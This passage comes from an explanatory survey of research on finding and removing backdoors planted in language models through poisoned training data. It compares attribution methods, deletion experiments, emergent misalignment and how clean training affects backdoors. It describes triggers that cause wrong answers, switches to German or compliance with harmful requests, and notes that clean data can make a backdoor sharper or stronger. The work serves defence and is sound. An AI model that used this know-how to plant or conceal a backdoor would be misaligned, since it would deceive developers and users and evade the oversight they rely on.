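The Hessian must also be positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. If the loss is flat in some direction, the inverse doesn't exist. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large networks typically have flat or downward-curving directions at the point where training stops. Researchers therefore use the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no downward-curving directions, and add a small amount of artificial curvature, called damping, in every direction. These changes make the formula computable but alter what it estimates, because damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the present weights.

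Bae and colleagues worked out that the repaired formula approximates the result of training the existing model to do worse on z, with penalties for changing its other predictions and for moving its weights. They tested this on five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the results of this penalised training, but only −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch.

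They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which is still good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. Later work also evaluates estimates against this quantity. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for instance, does so for whole groups of examples. The argument is reasonable for a developer deciding which documents to read, but less helpful for one who wants to know whether a backdoor would survive retraining without those documents, because the penalised training is a small edit to the old model.

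The formula also extrapolates from a tiny change in one example's weight. Removing one document in 15 billion is a small enough change for this to be reasonable, but removing many documents is not. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this linear extrapolation rose sharply as they removed more examples.

Adding up the influence scores of several examples assumes that each acts separately, but poisoned documents act together. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents when 250 would have been enough. Removing any one of them leaves 999, so the backdoor still works, though the loss on the query might change slightly. Each document can therefore have an influence close to zero even though together they are the whole cause of the backdoor. Perfect leave-one-out scores would have this problem too. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) describes a simpler case, in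 which removing a training example barely changes the model's prediction on an exact copy of it.

*f-INE* (2025) reports that randomness in training makes influence scores inconsistent from one run to the next, so removing high-scoring examples may not change the next model predictably. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for this randomness by studying how the data affects the whole range of models that training could produce. They show that influence functions arise naturally from this approach, without the assumption of a bowl-shaped loss. This gives influence functions a stronger theoretical basis, but it doesn't identify which documents shaped a developer's particular model.

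The standard formula also uses only the final weights. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), it cannot separate an example's effect in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning. For a poisoned model, that distinction can determine whether the repair costs $7 or $1 million.

### A test with filtered training data

Influence functions may still be useful in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them in November 2026 by choosing a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removing every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

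The models were versions of GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model, and the training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To test grammar, the experimenters used pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. To test factual knowledge, they used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", with a list of possible answers. They trained an additional model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia because their main collection contained few of the facts.

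They then kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. The main measure was precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the property. For comparison, they ran BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and does not use the model.

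| Property | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, filtered text | Best top-ten precision, influence methods | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 98% | 91% | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | 59% | 45% | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore") | 86% | 54% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 75% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
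| Facts, main collection | 19% | 15% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest. A method that computes gradients for millions of sentences found 30 percent of what a word search found with almost no computation. Word search probably did so well on "himself" because the pattern depends on a few specific words.

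The results also support a more favourable reading. In the large majority of combinations of property, method and training size, sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest. Most of the top ten sentences for grammar that lacked the property were still indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine words. For facts on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19 percent mentioned both. A model may well learn partly from sentences about Paris alone, since these are much more common than sentences about both Paris and France. Some errors occurred because the method gave too much weight to very short fragments, such as a place name and a date.

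These models are tiny by current standards, and the experimenters trained each one only once. They cite earlier findings that influence functions identify more abstract connections in larger models. Their scoring method used a matching incorrect answer for every query, which a real investigator might not have. Without these answers, the results for "himself" and "anymore" were considerably worse.

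An investigator looking for poison can tolerate some irrelevant documents if the search finds most of the bad ones. Precision in the top ten doesn't measure how many bad documents the search misses. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found a document supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

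The choice of method also affects which documents the investigator reads. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well, but the rankings from methods based on gradients, text similarity and shared words had little in common with one another.

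Gradient methods look better when the pool is small and the target is distinctive. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) hid 66 toxic examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. Gradient similarity reached 0.63 and word search 0.29. A more elaborate gradient method reached 0.66 but took 80 minutes. They also trained a small model to imitate gradient rankings. It scored 0.65 in about six minutes, including training, but does much worse on kinds of text it was not trained on.

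### Deleting and rewriting the highest-scoring examples

A ranking can look sensible and still be useless for changing the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they selected the 2.5 percent of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5 percent predicted to discourage it most. They then retrained with each group deleted or counted twice, and did the same with random examples for comparison.

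Neither change had a reliable effect. The results fluctuated during training, were not reliably better than those from random selection, and were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Giving the selected examples other weights produced no consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better than deleting them. Luo and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the answers. Abstention rose when the new answers were refusals and fell when they were direct answers, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. They found a similar contrast for refusal of harmful requests. On one safety test, where a higher score is better, the original model scored 0.84. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal gave 0.83, and deleting random ones gave 0.81. Replacing the answers in the supposedly supportive examples with compliant ones lowered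 the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples.

The ranking therefore contained information about which examples matter. But a rewritten example teaches the model something new, so the success of rewriting doesn't establish that the original example caused the behaviour. Deletion, which a developer depends on to remove poison, failed.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also had little success with deletion. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of documents that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model. This clearly worked better than removing random documents for only one behaviour, refusing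 harmful requests. About 0.2 percent of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10 percent ranked highest for that behaviour did not make the model say it less.

They argue that the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training, as part of a general picture of how an assistant talks, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, the habits still appeared, though some were weaker.

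A planted backdoor should be an easier case, because only the attacker's documents teach it. In a test closer to this situation, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, but training on the harmless half alone did not. They used each method to select 6,000 documents for removal and retrained on the rest.

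| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Risky documents removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each document | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each document | 6,000 | 0% |

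EK-FAC found 71 percent of the risky documents, but removing them helped only slightly more than random deletion. The other 1,751 were enough to keep most of the harmful behaviour, much as backdoors in image classifiers survived the removal of an incomplete list of poisoned examples. The similarity method removed slightly fewer risky documents than EK-FAC but halved the rate of harmful answers, so which ones remain may also matter. Asking a language model to read every document worked best, probably because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. Attribution would be most valuable against poison that an attacker has written to look innocent.

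### Exact influence, at the price of several training runs

Some of the inaccuracy comes from the approximations, and a newer method avoids most of them. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function by differentiating through the training run. The method fixes all the random choices, so that the same data always produces the same model weights. It then works backwards through the run and adds up how changing each example's weight in the training loss would have affected the final loss on the query. This doesn't require training to reach a minimum of the loss or the calculation of an inverse Hessian, and it includes the effect of each step on all the later ones.

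They tested the method by removing random sets of 1 percent of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, because the method extrapolates linearly.

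Ilyas and Engstrom's method takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. A query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, but their running time hardly grows with more queries, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom's method repeats the whole calculation for each one. In the worked example, a single query about pretraining would cost 3 to 5 million dollars, more than retraining the model. A query about fine-tuning would cost 21 to 35 dollars, so a developer who suspects the fine-tuning data could afford to investigate many outputs.

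The developer also has to be able to replay the training run exactly, and the run has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weight given to each training example have predictable effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by starting the analysis from the model after the first few hundred steps, but the method then can't trace anything to the data in those steps. Their tests also removed examples at random. Poisoned documents all teach the same behaviour, so removing them together could change the model much more abruptly than removing the same number of unrelated examples.

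## Tracing a backdoor to the documents that planted it

Attribution had little success with common behaviors such as using bold type, but a backdoor should be easier to trace. Deleting the suspected documents, retraining the model, and checking whether the trigger still works also provides a clear test of the attribution.

### A test on school science questions

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran this test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with a written explanation that ends in an answer. They poisoned 500 of these examples by following a correct explanation with a wrong final answer. The trigger was a short note after the question, and it worked only if the question also had a certain kind of label in front. In one poisoned example, the question is which is a living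 thing, a mug or a gorilla, and the final answer is the mug even though the explanation states that a mug is not a living thing.

Another 500 examples had the same kind of note but with a different label and a correct answer. They made the test harder, because a method that picked out every example with a note would be wrong half the time. The other 4,000 examples had no note. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted answer to 81 percent of the triggered questions and still answered about 94 percent of ordinary ones correctly.

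The experimenters then ranked all 5,000 examples with several attribution methods. Each method needs a number that stands for the behaviour under investigation, and they tried four:

- the loss on the whole response
- the loss on the explanation alone
- the score that the model gives to the planted answer
- the margin between that score and the score of the next best answer

They graded each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. As an investigator reads down a ranking from the top, recall is the share of all the poisoned documents found so far, and precision is the share of the documents read so far that are poisoned. The curve plots precision against recall. If ten documents include two poisoned ones, ranked first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first poisoned document and 2/4 at the second, so the area is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores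 about the share of poison in the data, which is 0.1 in their data.

Finally, they deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained. The table gives averages over three runs.

| How they chose the 500 examples | Precision-recall area | Poison found | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.11 | 11% | 81% |
| TRAK, answer score | 0.19 | 20% | 81% |
| LESS, answer margin | 0.21 | 24% | 80% |
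| Gradient similarity, answer score | 0.22 | 22% | 80% |
| TracIn, whole response | 0.48 | 50% | 56% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.49 | 49% | 57% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 0.78 | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer score | 0.87 | 84% | 5% |
| True list of the poison | 1 | 100% | 5% |

(LESS is another method that compares gradients, but it ignores their size.)

The best ranking therefore did as well as the true list. The remaining 5 percent is close to the model's error rate on ordinary questions, so the backdoor was effectively gone.

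The backdoor disappeared even though TracIn with the answer margin missed about 126 of the 500 poisoned examples. In the earlier experiment on image classifiers, about 100 of 500 altered pictures were enough to keep a backdoor working, so the number of misses that can be tolerated seems to depend on the model and the attack. Lists with about half the poisoned examples gave averages of 56 and 57 percent, but the results varied very widely, which suggests that some runs kept nearly all of the backdoor and others lost it.

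Most methods were hardly better than chance. The gap between TracIn and gradient similarity is especially informative because they differ mainly in that TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints. By the end of training the model has learned the poisoned examples, so their gradients probably contain less information about how those examples changed it.

The results also varied between models. The best TracIn ranking scored 0.86 on Google's Gemma-2-9B but only 0.46 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where its top 500 contained 47 percent of the poison. Similarity of internal activity did better on Llama, at 0.63, though it varied widely from run to run. The backdoor was weaker on Llama to begin with; its attack success rate was 49 percent. A defender who chose TracIn because it worked well on Qwen would have had a much worse list for Llama, and wouldn't have known before retraining.

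### Attribution after the backdoor has fired

The queries in these tests were prompts that contained the trigger, paired with the planted answer. Li and colleagues also tried queries that left out one or both. When the query kept the planted answer but left out the trigger, TracIn's score fell from 0.87 to 0.31. When it kept the trigger but had the correct answer in place of the planted one, the score fell to 0.06, which is worse than chance. Changing the number used to represent the behaviour did not restore the score for any of the mismatched queries.

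Attribution therefore works best for a defender who has seen the backdoor activate and kept the prompt. A defender who correctly guesses what the backdoor does, without knowing its trigger, gets a ranking that is better than chance but far from usable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a tester would have to guess the trigger, so testing the model is unlikely to reveal it.

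The defender also has to know which part of the output is wrong. In a separate test, the experimenters corrupted the final answer in some examples and swapped in an unrelated explanation in others. Measures based on the answer scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, while the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding the swapped explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer margin. Many studies default to the loss on the whole response, which cut TracIn's score almost in half in the backdoor test.

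Some methods look for training examples that affect the model's performance on clean documents, so they don't need a bad output to start from. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise text, using 1,000 clean documents as the query. The highest-scoring 20 percent of training examples contained 87 to 89 percent of the poison, and the top 10 percent contained 71 to 73 percent. This approach works only if the poison affects ordinary performance, and attackers design backdoors to affect it as little as possible.

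A defender who does have a triggered prompt might not need attribution. Searching the training data for the note in the science questions would return 1,000 examples, including all the poison, and deleting them all should remove the backdoor. Attribution is more useful when the defender can't tell which part of a long prompt is the trigger, or when the trigger never appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models that gave a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. The poison made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. They wanted to let dataset owners detect unauthorised use, but their result also means that a search for the trigger or the response can find nothing.

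### A method that found nearly all the poison

The best evidence for optimism comes from RepT (representation gradient tracing), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed as an alternative to comparing gradients over billions of weights. RepT looks at the internal activity of the model at one layer:

1. It records the activity at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request.
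2. It records the gradient at the first token of the response, which describes how the activity would have to change to make that response more likely.
3. It joins the two lists of numbers into a signature, and does the same for the bad output that the investigator wants to explain.
4. It ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the bad output.

RepT was tested on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, 250 of which were poisoned. Each poisoned instruction began with the same short token, and its response had a different sentiment from the original. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the backdoor worked more than 99 percent of the time. The 250 examples that RepT ranked highest included at least 99.7 percent of the poisoned examples on every model. The best of the six other methods found less than 8 percent, while picking 250 examples at random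 would find about 5 percent.

RepT also needs little computation. In a related test, it took 22 minutes to search the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model for harmful examples, while a standard influence function took 20 hours. With a 70-billion-weight model, RepT took about five hours, and 98.5 percent of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful.

A later experiment by the same group helps explain why the signature has two parts. When they searched for wrong answers using only the similarity of internal activity, the score was 0.10. Adding gradient information from both the query and the training example raised it to 0.98.

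The list of poisoned examples needed for retraining may therefore be quite easy to obtain when the fine-tuning set has a few thousand examples. This setting differs from a pretraining corpus in several ways. The investigator again started from prompts that had triggered the backdoor. Every poisoned example had the same token in the same place and the same kind of change in the response, so their signatures were probably very similar. The method relies on a clear boundary between prompt and response, which fine-tuning examples have and ordinary web pages lack. The fine-tuning was also the last training the model received, whereas poison in pretraining data may be followed by trillions of tokens of other text.

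Poison also made up a much larger share of these examples, one in 20, than it would of a pretraining corpus. In the worked example of a 15-trillion-token corpus with 15 billion documents, 250 poisoned documents would be one in 60 million. RepT wrongly placed about one harmless example in 10,000 among its top 250. At the same error rate, a search of the whole corpus would flag about 1.5 million harmless documents along with the poison. A developer could delete them all with little loss, since they would be only 0.01 percent of the text, but nobody could read them all to confirm that an attack had taken place. The search would also take nearly as much computation as pretraining did. Nobody has yet shown that RepT stays as accurate at that scale.

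### Tracing unsafe behaviour with no trigger

Researchers have also tried to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. This behaviour appears without a trigger, so investigators can easily collect examples of it. Tracing it is still hard because code with a security flaw looks nothing like the harmful answers it leads to.

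*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gradients reveal the connection between insecure code and a model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It compares the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. When one example of each kind was picked at random, the insecure one scored higher in this comparison 60 percent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 percent for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50 percent. The connection is real, but on the Qwen model it is too weak to produce a reliable list of the examples responsible.

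They also made the search much faster by using a model with only 0.6 billion weights and computing gradients for only its last four blocks of layers. This let them score 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. At that speed, scoring 15 billion documents of similar length would take about 130,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of the GPU-hours in the worked pretraining example. They then removed the 20 percent of examples most similar to unsafe responses and fine-tuned other models on the rest. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the success rate of an automated attack on its safety training fell from 48 to 37 percent. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it fell from 12 to 7 percent.

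A small stand-in model is less promising for tracing a backdoor, because it has never learned the connection between the trigger and the planted behaviour. Scores transfer imperfectly between models even without a trigger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of the same examples of bad advice across different models. For advice about cars, the rank correlations between most models were 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. The correlations between two training runs of the same model were 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples according to another model's scores was generally less effective than removing them according to the model's own.

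Good scores may still be little help with removal. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to 40 percent, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. The ranking was clearly informative, but the low-scoring examples were harmful too. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 300 examples, made the model as misaligned as training on the full set. An investigator would therefore have to find nearly all of the bad examples. As with the risky financial advice, a filter based on the text itself may find more of them than an influence score would. When the researchers mixed bad advice with good, an existing safety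 classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, and EK-FAC did less well.

Part of the difficulty is that using a particular output as the query tends to bring up training examples with similar wording instead of similar meaning, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues explain in *Concept Influence* (2026). They replaced the output with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". In four datasets that were half harmless and half bad, removing the examples this method ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by standard influence functions. A simplified version was 20 times as fast and, in many tests, about as good as the standard method. The investigator has to choose the trait in advance, so the approach is better suited to a suspected kind of harm than to an unknown backdoor.

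### When clean examples help to create the backdoor

A list of poisoned documents is useful only if particular documents caused the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a combination of poisoned and clean documents caused it.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists. It never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training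 on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

The likely reason is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training can link the trait to either. It tends to link the trait to the task because the task is a much larger part of the example. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, which contain no number task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation.

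Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that appears in ordinary conversations mentioning Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If we take a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 very similar clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03, which is consistent with the experiment, where general instruction data produced no German.

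The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in numbers. Fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the nineteenth century in 8 percent of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 current bird names raised this to 72 percent.

This makes it unclear what an attribution method should report. Deleting the 5,000 poisoned lists would prevent the backdoor, but so would deleting the 100,000 clean ones. A method that ranked the clean lists highly would correctly identify a cause of the backdoor, but it would direct the investigator to documents that aren't poisoned. A method that scores examples one at a time could also miss the clean lists, just as it could miss poisoned examples when there are more than enough to plant the backdoor.

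Testing suspicious data separately is unreliable for the same reason. A developer who fine-tuned a copy of the model on the 5,000 lists alone would see no German and might approve them. Replacing some of the poisoned lists with clean ones could even strengthen the backdoor. In training sets fixed at 30,000 lists, the model didn't learn the backdoor when all the lists were poisoned, but it answered Michael in German 59 percent of the time when 30 percent of them were poisoned.

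If the developer has the correct list of poisoned documents, retraining without them still works. The experiments used small models and almost entirely fine-tuning, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. A Gemma model learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, so clean data is not always needed to plant one. In the science-question experiment, deleting 500 clean examples left the backdoor as strong as before.

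### What the investigator needs to have kept

All these methods rank documents that the investigator has. A developer may have discarded the training text to save storage or to comply with a licence or a privacy request. Downloading it again from the web is unreliable, because pages change and an attacker can take down a poisoned page after a model has trained on it. The investigator also needs the exact text used in training, after filtering and formatting, and a record of which documents were used in each training stage.

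Missing checkpoints can be almost as damaging. TracIn needs them, and in the science-question test the same kind of comparison scored 0.22 instead of 0.87 when it used only the final weights. RepT needs only the final model and the data, so it is more practical for a developer who kept nothing else.

Records of the model's conversations matter because they can contain the trigger. If a user reports a strange answer and the company has already deleted the prompt, the investigator has only a query like the one that scored 0.31. A company that deletes conversations quickly for privacy reasons may therefore lose its best evidence about a backdoor.

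People who only downloaded a model's weights usually have no pretraining documents to rank. Li and colleagues could trace the examples they had added to Qwen3-8B, but could not have traced a backdoor from its original pretraining this way. Olmo and Pythia are exceptions because their developers also published the pretraining data.

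## What further training on clean data does to a backdoor

A developer who cannot list the poisoned documents can still continue training the model on data they trust, and they don't need to know the trigger either. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens cost about $7 in the worked example. Most developers already fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, and people who download a model often fine-tune it again for their own purposes.

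Further training on clean data may remove a backdoor, because neural networks tend to lose skills that new training doesn't exercise, and clean data doesn't exercise the planted behaviour. This loss happens when new training changes the weights that the old skill depends on. If clean training leaves those weights alone, the backdoor remains.

### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, can show how this works. Its output is

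output = a · x + b · s

Here x is the ordinary content of the input, a number between −1 and 1, and s is the strength of the trigger signal, which is 10 when the trigger is present and 0 when absent. In the clean data, the correct output is x, so a should be 1. An attacker's poisoned data has raised b to 5, so an input with the trigger gives an output of about 50. Suppose the model shows the planted behaviour whenever its output is above 20.

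The loss on each example is half the squared difference between the output and the target. The gradients are then

gradient for a = (output − target) · x

gradient for b = (output − target) · s

In a clean example, s is 0, so the gradient for b is 0 however large the error is. Clean training can correct a, but b stays at 5 no matter how long training runs. A developer watching the loss on clean data would see the model improve but would learn nothing about b.

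Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the data gives it a gradient. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, each step multiplies b by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 steps b is

5 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.95

Halving b this way would take about 693,000 steps.

In real networks, a weight rarely serves only one purpose. If clean inputs also produce a weak trigger signal, with s equal to 1, perhaps because they contain words similar to the trigger, the attacker's change to b causes an error of 5 on clean examples, and training pushes b down. If x averages zero across the clean data and there is no weight decay, each step multiplies b by 1 − 10⁻⁵, so b falls to 4.52 after 10,000 steps and 1.84 after 100,000. Although b shrinks at every step, the attack success rate stays near 100 percent until b drops below 2, after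 roughly 90,000 steps, and the planted behaviour stops.

The erosion can also stop before the backdoor is gone. Suppose every clean example has x = 1 as well as s = 1. Lowering either weight then reduces the error, and training lowers both equally until a is −1.5 and b is 2.5. The output on clean examples is now 1, which is correct, so the gradients are zero and the weights stop changing. With the trigger, the output is −1.5 + 25 = 23.5, so the backdoor still works. Clean examples with other values of x would produce errors and restart the erosion.

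### Whether a clean step weakens or strengthens a backdoor

Nobody can simply pick out the weights that respond to the trigger in a network with billions of them, so Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a formula that covers all the weights at once. The formula uses the clean gradient, G_clean, which comes from the loss on clean data, and the backdoor gradient, G_backdoor, which comes from the backdoor loss. The backdoor loss measures how unlikely the model is to give the planted response when the trigger is present, so a low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor.

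A clean training step changes the weights by −η · G_clean, where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The product in brackets is an inner product, computed by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. TracIn uses the same calculation to estimate how a training example affected a query.

- If the product is zero, the clean step leaves the backdoor as it was. This is the case in the two-weight model when clean inputs give no trigger signal and a is already correct.
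- If the product is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. This happens when clean inputs give a weak trigger signal, because the clean data pushes b down while the planted behaviour needs it to stay high.
- If the product is positive, the same change to the weights improves both clean performance and the planted behaviour, so the clean step strengthens the backdoor.

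Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, which would make the dot product close to zero. Research on unlearning also suggests that poison shifts weights in directions that clean data does not reach. Both points favour the backdoor's survival, but neither settles what happens over thousands of training steps, because even a slightly negative product can add up.

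The formula describes a single small step. Both gradients change as the weights move, so the product at the start of training doesn't determine where training ends. A developer also can't calculate the backdoor gradient without knowing the trigger and the planted response, so the formula is mainly useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

### Continued training on clean text

Souly and colleagues tested how much clean text it takes to dilute a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

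That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and its backdoor was about as strong. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the difference in size could have masked some dilution by the clean text. But the result was similar when the experimenters varied the amount of clean text and kept the model size fixed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 in fine-tuning also made little difference. These results are roughly what the two-weight model predicts when clean examples give b no gradient.

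In those pretraining runs, poisoned documents were spread throughout training. To test the effect of clean text after poisoning stops, Souly and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model that switches from English to German. They planted the backdoor in three ways, varying how many poisoned examples each poisoned batch contained and how often those batches appeared. All three versions had an attack success rate close to 100 percent before the clean training began. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

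The success rate fell slowly in all three versions, but at different speeds. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first, yet was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from three cases, but the results show that backdoors that look equally strong right after poisoning can respond quite differently to clean training.

In another run, they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training and finished the run on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, a drop of 15 percentage points between the 10th and 100th steps would be followed by another 15 by the 1,000th step and 15 more by the 10,000th. A developer who saw the early drop could easily overestimate how quickly the rest of the backdoor would disappear.

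Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when its input contained a phrase that resembled the trigger. These mistakes soon became rare, while the real trigger continued to work. A short period of clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident.

Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes worked much better. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with ordinary, harmless instructions. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the clean training may have only suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

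Clean data works faster when it contradicts the planted behaviour. For the German backdoor, the experimenters wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. One hundred of these cut the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to below 30 percent. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but the developer had to know that the backdoor made the model write German.

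Clean data can strengthen a backdoor if the model trains on it together with the poison. This happened with the model that learned to answer Michael in German, and Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also trained the classifier on other digits with correct labels. It later mistook 9.8 percent of patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

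This is probably because, as in the German case, clean examples without the trigger leave the trigger as the best predictor of the planted behaviour. Adding clean data while the poison is still in the training set is therefore different from training on clean data afterwards, and a developer can't assume that mixing in clean data helps.

### From pretraining to a finished assistant

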